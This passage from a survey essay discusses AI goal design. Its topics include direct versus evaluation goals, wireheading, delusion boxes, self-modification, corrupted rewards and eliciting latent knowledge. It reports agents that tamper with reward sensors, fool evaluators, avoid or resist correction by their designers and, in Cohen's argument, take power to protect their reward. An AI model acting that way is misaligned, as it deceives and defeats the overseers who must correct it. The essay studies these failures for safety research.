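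By the end, Foster agreed that direct goals weren't obviously more promising, though on balance he still preferred them. He argued that even if people could fully see an AI's reasoning, an AI that wants high scores would be safe only while they prevented it from deceiving them, and it wouldn't care whether this restraint kept working. If people understood its mind well enough to restrain it, he didn't see why they wouldn't use that knowledge to give it the goal they wanted.

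Shah answered that people often don't know what goal they want an AI to have. Foster had pointed out earlier that a direct goal doesn't require an exact definition, since researchers have used human feedback to train an agent to do a backflip without defining one. But somebody still has to decide to reward backflips, or diamonds instead of sapphires. An evaluator that is uncertain which stone is better can give the highest score to a plan that helps resolve the uncertainty. For open-ended work such as philosophy, Shah said he would choose an evaluation goal over a direct one if forced to, but he expected some third design to do better.

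They disagreed less about what trained AI would look like. Both thought that most systems in the near to medium term would probably have direct goals, even if designers trained them with methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge. Shah still wanted research on better oversight, because it could help designers notice when an AI had learned a subtly wrong value. Turner worried that researchers who thought in terms of evaluation goals would waste time trying to build evaluators that nothing could exploit.

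### How imperfect can a value be?

Turner developed his claim that values can be imperfect in a later essay. By a value he means something that influences an agent's decisions in certain situations, and he calls these influences *shards*. His example is a fondness for candy, made up of many smaller rules:

- If candy is in the centre of your view, grab it.
- If your hunger is above 50, your sugar level is below 6 and the plan you are considering could get you candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
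- If you hear the word "candy" and your hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real fondness for candy might consist of a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. Someone would still like candy if they lost the salivation rule, if its hunger threshold fell from 20 to 14, or if the word that triggered it were "sweets". Turner concludes that it makes little sense to call a value perfect or imperfect.

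He also argues that there is nothing in the candy lover's head to maximise. A plan that made the relevant brain cells fire as fast as possible would probably involve no candy. The rules help decide which plans the person looks for, but the person isn't looking for plans that set off the rules. In Turner's terms, values steer the search, whereas an actor with an evaluation goal searches for plans that its evaluator will rate highly, so the evaluator, unlike a value, has to withstand a deliberate attack.

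Values can also influence what an agent chooses to think about. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this and isn't already there, he can stay away and try to break the habit. Turner expects a thoughtful AI to similarly avoid situations and ideas that would turn it against its values.

The candy example shows that a value can survive the loss of a few rules, but it is less reassuring about rules that point at the wrong thing. Turner himself says that replacing "candy" with "flower" in every rule would produce someone who eats flowers when hungry. Shah's examples of pictures and quartz are errors of this kind. Shah never claimed that an AI needs perfect values, so Turner's example mostly doesn't answer his objection.

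Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that evaluators can tolerate missing pieces too. Suppose an evaluator compares each plan with a billion graded patterns and takes a weighted average of the grades. Its scores would probably change little if it lost a few patterns. Byrnes thought Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging evaluators that face an enormous range of unusual plans.

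Another reader worried that small changes in a value might have large effects. In their example, a slightly stronger liking for candy could lead an AI to decide that it should kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such sudden shifts would happen and called them a key source of danger. He thought many other changes would be harmless, and wanted to learn which changes were dangerous.

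Another critic doubted that a very intelligent agent would keep its values as a loose collection of rules. In the critic's example, a pandemic forces value-child to study from a tropical island with his grandmother, who never disciplines him, and he can put off his recorded lectures forever. His old rules for avoiding distracting friends don't help there, so he needs to adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. The critic expected advanced AI to do this with all its values. It would study its own habits, work out what they were for, and start maximising that.

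The result might be very different from the original habits. A kind person who dislikes killing and enjoys cheering people up might turn these feelings into strict utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most welfare, and go to well-intentioned extremes. An AI might likewise conclude that its concern for humans was really concern for something more abstract that doesn't require humans. If the critic is right, Turner's tolerance for imperfect values applies only to an early stage of an AI's development. Both accounts are speculation about how an advanced mind would organise itself.

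### Using a score and wanting a score

Byrnes suspected that part of the dispute came from confusing two kinds of AI. In the first kind, one part of the program lists possible plans and another part scores them. In the second kind, the AI's model of the world also includes its own scoring system, and the AI prefers plans that it expects to make that system produce a high score. Byrnes compares the score to the human feeling that something is a good idea. Almost by definition, people do what they feel motivated to do, but only a certain kind of hedonist thinks about how to get that feeling and does whatever will produce it.

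By this test, the Bill who wants his diamonds back merely uses a score, while the Bill who wants to believe he has diamonds wants the score itself. Byrnes said the represented evaluator doesn't have to be part of the AI, so the distinction also covers an AI that wants the gemmologist's approval. Turner replied that he kept expecting to find a disagreement but didn't.

The distinction clarifies Turner's claim but also narrows it. An AI can use its score properly and still have a scoring system that mistakes moissanite for diamond. Byrnes argued that this is the same problem as a mistaken evaluator. The programmer's idea of a diamond may differ from the AI's, just as it may differ from an evaluator's. If it differs from the AI's, the AI will think it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, while the programmer will think it has exploited a loophole.

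Turner had answered a similar point by noting that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for ways their tastes differ. This fairly describes the child's motive, and it supports the view that direct and evaluation goals are different kinds of motive. But designers also care about what the AI makes, and a wrong direct goal can lead to results that are just as bad.

The distinction is also harder to apply to an actual program. Turner wrote a rough program for an AI whose goal is diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing and generates five possible changes. It keeps the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, then tries to improve the plan again. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary actor with a grader, and asked what change would turn it into the kind of agent Turner opposed. Turner's first answer was to have the program predict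 the output of a diamond grader instead of the number of diamonds.

Shah objected that both versions use a prediction to choose plans, and that the second might work well if the grader gave low scores to plans that would trick or replace it. Turner added that the two agents would think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman have different ideas partly because they have spent years caring about different things. Similarly, an AI rewarded in training for high grader outputs would have learned tricks for getting them, so it might think of studying the grader's code. An AI rewarded for diamonds would mostly think of ways to make diamonds.

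Shah agreed, but said this made safety depend on how designers had trained the AI, which Turner's comparison had left out. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent.

### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner set out a training proposal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Its basic idea is to take a pretrained model and reward it whenever it collects diamonds. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led the model to the diamonds, and Turner hopes that a desire for diamonds will be among them. Once the AI has this desire and can reflect on its own thinking, it should realise that fooling itself, or letting its values change, would mean fewer diamonds. It would then protect its goal without anyone having to grade all its plans. Turner acknowledges open questions, and says only that he doesn't consider the approach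 fundamentally blocked.

Human judges have to do much less under the proposal than under an evaluation goal. They don't have to recognise every plan that might deceive them, and during training they can use stones they have already tested. But even if every reward follows a real diamond, the AI could learn to want clear stones or sparkle. Designers could add moissanite and quartz to training and withhold rewards for them, but this would rule out only the mistakes they had thought of. Foster raised a related concern that a desire learned in one setting may not become active in another.

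Turner also wrote an imaginary argument with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The imagined Soares accuses him of hiding the hard part of the problem in a less obvious place. Turner asks where in the story the AI would start trying to fool its own judgement, if the earlier steps have gone as described. Soares replies that a smarter AI will consider more options, including more that fool it. Turner answers that an AI that wants diamonds wouldn't want to become "smart" in a way that made it delude itself.

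The imagined Soares then objects that the AI would have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner replies that not all alignment problems are equally hard, and that the AI would have several advantages in solving this one. But his answer shows only that the AI would want to avoid harmful changes to its mind. It would also have to recognise them in advance, and Shah's comparison with brain editing is a reason to doubt that it always could. Turner also assumes that the early training worked, which Shah disputes.

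Even a successful diamond-maker might not show how to build an AI that cares about people. One reader pointed out that an AI trained to value humans might keep them alive but in a coma, or kill them and preserve their history. The AI might also have strong opinions about whether copying a mind into a computer counts as death. The idea of valuing humans is less precise than an AI would need it to be. Yudkowsky chose diamonds to avoid that difficulty, so Turner's training story doesn't have to address it.

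## Can an agent judge futures by its own standard instead of seeking a high score?

Byrnes's distinction between using a score and wanting one has a counterpart in mathematical models of agents, in which researchers write down exactly what an agent maximises and work out what it would do. Much of this work dates from the early 2010s and began with a worry about reward-maximising agents, which have a reason to take control of whatever produces their reward. Researchers wanted a formula that would remove this reason.

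The diamond factory shows how the formulas differ. Suppose a counting program has replaced the inspector. Every evening it counts the diamonds in the camera's picture of the vault and sends the AI that number as a reward. The AI can carry out one of four plans:

- make 10 diamonds and put them in the vault
- edit the counting program so that it reports 1,000
- hold a photograph of 1,000 diamonds in front of the camera
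- grow 1,000 moissanites, which the standard mistakes for diamonds

Only the 10 diamonds are any use to the designers. In every design below, assume that the standard counts hard clear stones.

### The reward maximiser

A reward maximiser predicts the histories that might follow each of its possible actions, where a history is a record of everything the agent does and observes. It then takes the action a with the highest value of

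Σ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all possible histories h. P(h | a) is the probability the agent assigns to history h if it takes action a, and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards it receives in that history. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has this form.

If the only reward is tonight's count, making diamonds earns 10 and each of the other plans earns 1,000. The one plan the designers want therefore scores lowest, and the rest tie. Growing a thousand stones can go wrong, so the AI would probably edit the program or hold up the photograph instead. It may do this knowing that the vault is empty, because the formula scores plans only by their reward and doesn't include what is in the vault.

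In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that such agents would alter their surroundings to get reward whether or not they achieved what their designers intended. This is usually called *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains and neglected to eat.

### The observation-utility maximiser

Dewey proposed an agent that has no reward signal. The designers give it a utility function U that rates whole histories, and it maximises

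Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Dewey's agent differs from a reward maximiser even if U is the same rule that the counting program uses. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difference in a 2017 essay, *Stable Pointers to Value*. He imagines the rule inside a box. A reward maximiser learns to predict the box's output and plans to make it large, so it will modify the box if this brings more reward. Dewey's agent uses the current box to rate each future it imagines, including futures in which someone has modified the box, so the modification does not raise the rating.

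Suppose U counts the hard clear stones in the camera's last picture. Editing the counting program now scores 0, because the AI predicts a picture of an empty vault and counts the stones itself. But the photograph and the fakes each still score 1,000, so the AI has a strong reason to interfere with the camera, though none to interfere with the counting program.

U can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the designers could give a score of 0 to any history in which the agent holds up a photograph, but they would then need a rule for every other trick. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, because the function can reward only that behaviour. In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, walking right and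 stopping. They add that this is no use in practice, since programming the behaviour directly would usually be easier.

Dewey's form is also too general to guarantee safety, so any safety has to come from the choice of U. For any agent, we can define a U that is 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for all others. The agent maximises this U, so Dewey concludes that every agent counts as an observation-utility maximiser, including one that spends its whole life photographing diamonds.

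### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the photograph trick a general form. They put a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses. The world sends an observation o, the box turns it into d(o), and the agent perceives only d(o). At first the box leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can send it a new program as part of any action. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use it:

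- The reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from the reward it observes. It programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet a goal, and prefers to meet it early. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that will do.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for guessing its next observation correctly. It makes the box produce something easy to guess.
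- The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out theories about its environment. It won't use the box consistently, because the box hides the part of the world it has yet to learn about.

Ring and Orseau work out how sure the reinforcement-learning agent has to be that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be that probability, r the average reward the agent expects without using the box, and 1 the maximum reward. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which allows for a full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box at the latest when it is more than about 67% sure, and exploring will normally make it surer than that.

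The goal-seeking agent matters most for Dewey's proposal. It receives no reward signal and judges futures by its own rule, but that rule refers only to observations, like the rule of an AI that counts stones in a camera picture.

Ring and Orseau label their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than "theorems" and "proofs". Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment, though they expect that one still learning about its environment would behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Although such an agent wouldn't bother with the photograph, it would be little help in the factory because it would make diamonds only as long as it could learn something from them.

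Ring and Orseau also consider what happens when the world can change the agent's program. A reward maximiser with a delusion box can give itself full reward forever, provided nobody alters its code. In a simplified case, they argue that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive unaltered. So a factory AI that had edited the counter would have a reason to keep the staff from repairing it, and might act on that reason rather than sit idle.

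### A utility function over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to stop computing utility from observations alone. In the design that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes, the agent first uses its history to learn a model q of its environment, including parts it cannot see. It then computes utility from the state of the modelled world:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

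Here z is one possible course of events in the modelled world, and P(z | h, q) is its probability given everything the agent has done and seen. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the vault holds 10 stones and a 10% chance that it is empty, it values the vault at 9. The agent still chooses the action with the highest expected U(h), as Dewey's does.

Hibbard got the idea from his dogs. As he wrote, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his mental model, not on anything he could see or hear. Watching a film that evening would change his observations but not his beliefs about the dogs.

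In the factory, the AI knows that it put the photograph there, so its model still contains an empty vault and the photograph scores 0. Editing the counter also scores 0. The real diamonds score 10, but the fakes score 1,000 because the vault contains a thousand hard clear stones.

Hibbard tests the design in two very small artificial worlds. One contains a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new setting at random. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the switch's current setting. If it watches the switch, it can match three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to feed itself invented observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. More generally, an agent with a goal in the world usually needs accurate information about the world to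 achieve it.

Hibbard acknowledges that these two examples are not a general proof. The agent's motive to keep observing also depends on some uncertainty. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned a perfect model could predict everything without further observations, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself, though it would have no reason to do so.

A more practical difficulty is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to a particular part of the model. Instead, they supply a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. Hibbard accepts that the specification might fit nothing, or several things. The fit can also change as the agent's concepts change. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable specifications.

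The agent's model of the world can also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. An AI whose model described moissanite as carbon could fill the vault with fakes even if its utility function defined diamond perfectly.

### Would the agent rewrite its own standard?

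If the counting program that serves as the standard is part of the AI, and the AI can rewrite its own code, then it could edit the counter and so change what it wants. Hibbard argued that an agent would not choose to do this, because it would judge possible changes by its present utility function. His proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

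Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a stronger result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They begin with an AI that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit commands in place of moves, including one that would replace its utility function with the instruction "return 1". Whether it sends that command depends on how it values the future, and they compare three ways it could do so.

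A *hedonistic* agent maximises Σ γᵏ × u_later(h), where k counts the steps ahead, γ is a number below 1 that makes distant steps count for less, and u_later is whatever utility function the agent will have by then. Rewriting that function to give 1 for everything produces the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Playing chess cannot produce a larger total, so the hedonistic agent sends the command.

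An *ignorant* agent maximises Σ γᵏ × u_now(h), using its present utility function for every step, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. Rewriting its goal therefore seems to make no difference, so the agent has no reason either to send the command or to avoid it, and it may ruin itself by accident.

A *realistic* agent maximises the same sum but correctly predicts how it would act after the change. It sees that a player satisfied with every position will lose a lot of games. Losing is bad by its present standard, so it doesn't send the command.

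Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of each modification and judges the future by its current utility function. They prove that the realistic agent may still change itself, for example to run faster, but any new version it adopts will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that some best policy leaves the agent unmodified. This theorem covers every best policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

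The theorem assumes that the agent starts with a policy that is optimal under the realistic formula and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and its predictions about the world don't depend on which modifications it has made, so the result doesn't cover a case in which somebody pays the agent to change its goals. The guarantee applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to. In other situations, the agent might act badly under its later policies.

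Even when all these conditions are met, Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't stop the agent from altering what it perceives. The chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but it might rewrite the chessboard program to report victories. In the factory, an AI that counts stones in the camera picture would not edit its own counter, but it would hold the photograph up to the camera. To reject both tricks, the AI has to apply its present standard to a model of the vault, as assumed in the last row of the table.

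| Design | 10 diamonds | Edited counter | Photograph | 1,000 fakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Anything but the diamonds |
| Observation-utility maximiser, counting stones in the picture | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Photograph or fakes |
| Utility over a learned model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Fakes |
| Present utility function, applied to a learned model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | Fakes |

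### Protecting the standard and correcting it

A realistic agent protects its utility function from its designers as well as from itself. If the designers made a mistake in the function and try to fix it, the agent will treat the fix like any other harmful modification. Everitt and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem in 2016, and their later work on reward tampering offers a partial answer.

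It uses another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid world. Two switches determine whether the agent gains or loses a point for each diamond and each rock in the goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the switches are mistakenly set to reward rocks at the start. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user sets the switches correctly. The agent can also flip the switches itself by standing on them.

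An ordinary reward maximiser sets both switches to plus one and collects everything. It maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the setting of the switches at that step. An agent could instead maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θ_now), which scores every future state with the present setting. Flipping a switch can't directly increase this sum, because the agent's actions can't change what the setting already is.

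The setting still matters indirectly, because it affects what the agent will do later. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. One agent takes the effect into account. It leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user, because after being corrected it would stop collecting rocks. The other agent plans as if it will keep its present goal forever, whatever happens to the switches. It doesn't flip them or avoid the user, so if its route takes it past the user, it accepts the correction.

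The second kind of agent seems preferable when the designers may have made a mistake. But because it cares only about its current goal, it might push the diamonds somewhere it can never get them back while it is collecting rocks. The agent that protects its goal is better if the main danger is an accident that scrambles the switches. The choice may not always be deliberate, since it may follow from the learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard learning algorithms, which suggest that some versions of SARSA tend to protect the goal, while Q-learning tends to ignore future changes to it.

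These results also require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can read the function, because an agent might then change its goal to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not its own settings. For the agent that protects its goal, changes to the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function to learn from the user's reaction.

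To address the photograph problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of computing reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its camera. In their example, the agent sees where the diamonds are before it puts any fake pictures on its lens, so its beliefs can keep track of the real ones. They say this solves the problem only if the reward function reads the beliefs accurately. If it misreads some of them, the agent may get reward by entering a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success. A learned model may store its beliefs as the internal state of a neural network, so reading them accurately could be hard.

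Designers can combine belief-based reward with the agent that ignores future changes to its goal. Under the stated assumptions, the combined agent has no reason to tamper with its reward function or with the information that reaches it. This improves on the reward maximiser, and the improvement doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to find ways to tamper. But the combined agent could still grow moissanite, which is gaming rather than tampering.

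### What a built-in standard leaves open

Dewey's agent solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which the designers already have a function they want maximised and need only connect it to the agent properly. In the hard problem, they can't write that function down. For example, they might want an AI to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make the person easier to satisfy. Demski says they need a *stable pointer* to the person's values, which is a way of referring to those values that keeps picking out the same thing even when the AI could change the person.

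The example of the factory's old inspector shows why a built-in standard isn't enough. Suppose the AI's utility function gives each future the number that the inspector will type. The AI has a model of the world, judges every future by its present standard and will never rewrite that standard. It will still drug the inspector if this makes him type a larger number, because that future rates higher by its standard. The self-modification theorem doesn't rule this out. An agent's own standard can be an evaluation goal, and the agent will then protect that goal as carefully as it would a better one.

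Dewey suggested that an agent could be uncertain about its utility function and learn which of several candidates is right. Demski doubts that this solves the hard problem, because it isn't obvious how to set up the uncertainty, and how an agent could learn what its feedback refers to is itself a large question. He also describes agents that seek a person's approval as an attempt to turn the hard problem into the easy one, by using the person as the box. The AI would judge each plan by what the person, as she is now, would think of it. It would gain nothing by drugging her, because her drugged opinion wouldn't count.

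In his follow-up essay, Turner discusses Demski's explanation and says his own objection is different. Evaluation-child already applies his model of his mother's judgement directly to every future he imagines, and he still ends up drawing runes.

The formulas can't show whether the boy's motive is to blame, because they don't distinguish a wish for high ratings from a sincere but mistaken standard. They do support Turner's narrower point about errors. Applying a standard directly removes the motive to tamper with it but doesn't correct its mistakes. An AI that counts hard clear stones would guard its counter and ignore the photograph, but still grow the moissanite.

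## Can feedback show an agent that the goal is the world and not the signal?

Designers who can't write down a utility function might let the agent learn one by rewarding it when things go well and leaving it to work out what the rewards are for. An inspector who rewards the factory AI for diamonds hopes it will conclude that diamonds are the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it may instead conclude that the reward is the goal, and that no observation could prove it wrong. In their terms, the agent can't separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about.

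### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He first assumes away the problem of judging outcomes by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, and it is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

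Let b be the number on the box at some moment, c the number the camera sees and r the reward. The agent can form at least two hypotheses:

- r = b, so the reward is the number on the box. Cohen calls this the *distal* model, because the box is further from the agent's own computation.
- r = c, so the reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen calls this the *proximal* model.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, b and c have always been equal, so both hypotheses predict every past reward exactly. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change their relative odds, so no number of readings like these would make the agent surer that the box is what matters.

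The agent can tell the two models apart with an experiment. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1 and rejects the distal model. The experiment couldn't have favoured the distal model, because every reward the agent gets passes through the camera.

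The agent now has a reason to gain and keep control of what the camera records. The sheet of paper alone wouldn't be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. Cohen expects a sufficiently capable agent to take power first, so that nobody can interfere, and then to keep strengthening its defences. It will use energy even to cut the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million.

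One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels a reward. The agent could then suppose that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which also fits the new data. But each correction makes the proximal model slightly more complicated without changing the distal model. Cohen thought that enough corrections might lead an agent to disregard the proximal model from the start, and said he would like someone to investigate whether this is reasonable.

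### The assumptions and their critics

Cohen gave Hear This Idea six assumptions behind the prediction that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't begin by treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
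4. Experiments cost it little.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that some plan for taking control would work.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at any contest it is possible to win.

A calculation illustrates the second and fourth assumptions. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%, the box shows 0.6, and the agent expects to act for another million steps. If the proximal model is right and the agent can keep the paper in place, it gains 0.4 per step, or 400,000 in total. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 4,000, while a test that wastes one step loses at most 1. But an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and thinks the distal model is a billion times more likely has no reason to run the test.

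Cohen describes agents that don't fit the assumptions. A chess program fails the third, because the theory that winning brings reward is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that checks whether the program has won. A short-sighted agent can fail the fourth, because an experiment takes up too much of the time it plans for. Cohen has also deliberately designed an agent that violates the second, and he thinks it could be safe. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the second assumption.

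Other critics question whether the agent would care about its reward at all. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems need not plan for reward. One of the interviewers compared training to breeding from the dog in each litter that does a task best. None of the dogs learns that anyone is selecting them. An agent might even understand where its reward comes from and still not want it. One critic gives the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them. On this view, the agent might still seize the reward button, but it would do so to stop further training from changing its values.

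Cohen responds by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. If someone objects that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen would describe the same program as believing reward comes from winning. He prefers this wording because it shows how strongly the program must favour that belief from the start.

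The video games show that a flexible agent has to learn from signals, but not that it must come to want them. A player can learn the rules from the scoreboard and have no interest in points won by cheating. Such a player has a firm prior view that the score is about the game, which the third assumption rules out. Much of the disagreement with Turner is therefore about whether training gives an agent this kind of view. Cohen argues that past rewards can't supply it, because they fit both models equally well. It would have to come from the way the learning algorithm generalises.

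### When the reward itself is wrong

Unlike Cohen's box, which is always right, real rewards are often wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that know their rewards may be false. In their model, each state s of the world has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C(s, R(s)), where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there even though the true reward may be 0.

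"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an ideal agent that knows exactly which world it is in. Its first theorem is that if any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any agent could have, so no agent can do much better than the worst one.

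The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption makes the observed rewards the same as in the original. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other. The robot therefore has no better grounds for leaving the shower to bake cakes than for staying, because the cake reward might be the false one.

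Everitt and colleagues say this isn't surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They therefore make the task easier by assuming that the designers guarantee certain states are safe from corruption, that at most q of the other states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common. They then compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it.

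Even with this help, both agents can fail almost completely. If n states might be corrupt, the agents can lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 out of a possible 1 when n is 100. The agent that wants true reward visits every state and settles in the one whose reading seems the best sign of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes there will correct its mistake, so it can stay in the shower forever even though it wants true reward and has no wish to fool itself.

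### Judging the shower from the kitchen

The robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor doesn't work. If the reward it observes in a state is too high, no observation from another state can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another. A robot might get this feedback by watching which actions a person chooses, reading stories about how people behave, or asking someone for a careful opinion of a situation the robot isn't in.

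They illustrate this with two states, such as a kitchen and a shower. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room gives false readings. An ordinary robot gets a reading only for the room it is in. If it reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, both readings could be right, or the kitchen's could be wrong and both rooms worth 1, or the shower's could be wrong and both worth 0. Suppose instead that the robot gets readings for both rooms in each room. If it reads 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower in both places, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both rooms would be giving false readings.

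If the readings conflict, the robot needs more viewpoints. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt room, three viewpoints are enough, because the accurate readings from the kitchen and the hall outnumber the false one from the shower. Under these conditions, the average regret of an agent that pursues true reward approaches zero over time.

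The vote works only if errors depend on where the robot is when it receives the reading. A short circuit in the shower causes this kind of error. But an inspector who mistakes moissanite for diamond will do so whichever room the robot is in, so a vote would confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

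Decoupled feedback also gives Cohen's agent evidence that the camera can't provide. A person in an office far from the box can tell it that a world with paper over the lens is bad, which counts against the idea that the camera's reading is all that matters. But the agent might then suppose that the goal is to get good reports from the office, and try to take over the office. The theorem excludes this by assuming that at most q states are ever corrupt, but it doesn't provide a way to keep a powerful agent from corrupting more.

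### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes nobody can tell what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. It searches through possible sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People then judge the predicted video. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

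However, the AI predicted that video correctly, so its predictions must take account of the tampering. To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the AI, called a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard cases.

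Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If the people who label the examples make any mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. After an undetectable theft, the translator would answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator that it is still there.

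In the vault problem, as with the box and the camera, the truth and the signal agree throughout training. The problem is only which of two ways of answering questions the training will produce. It can arise even if the AI doesn't want reward or run experiments on it, so Turner's objection to Cohen doesn't apply.

### Trying to train the honest reporter

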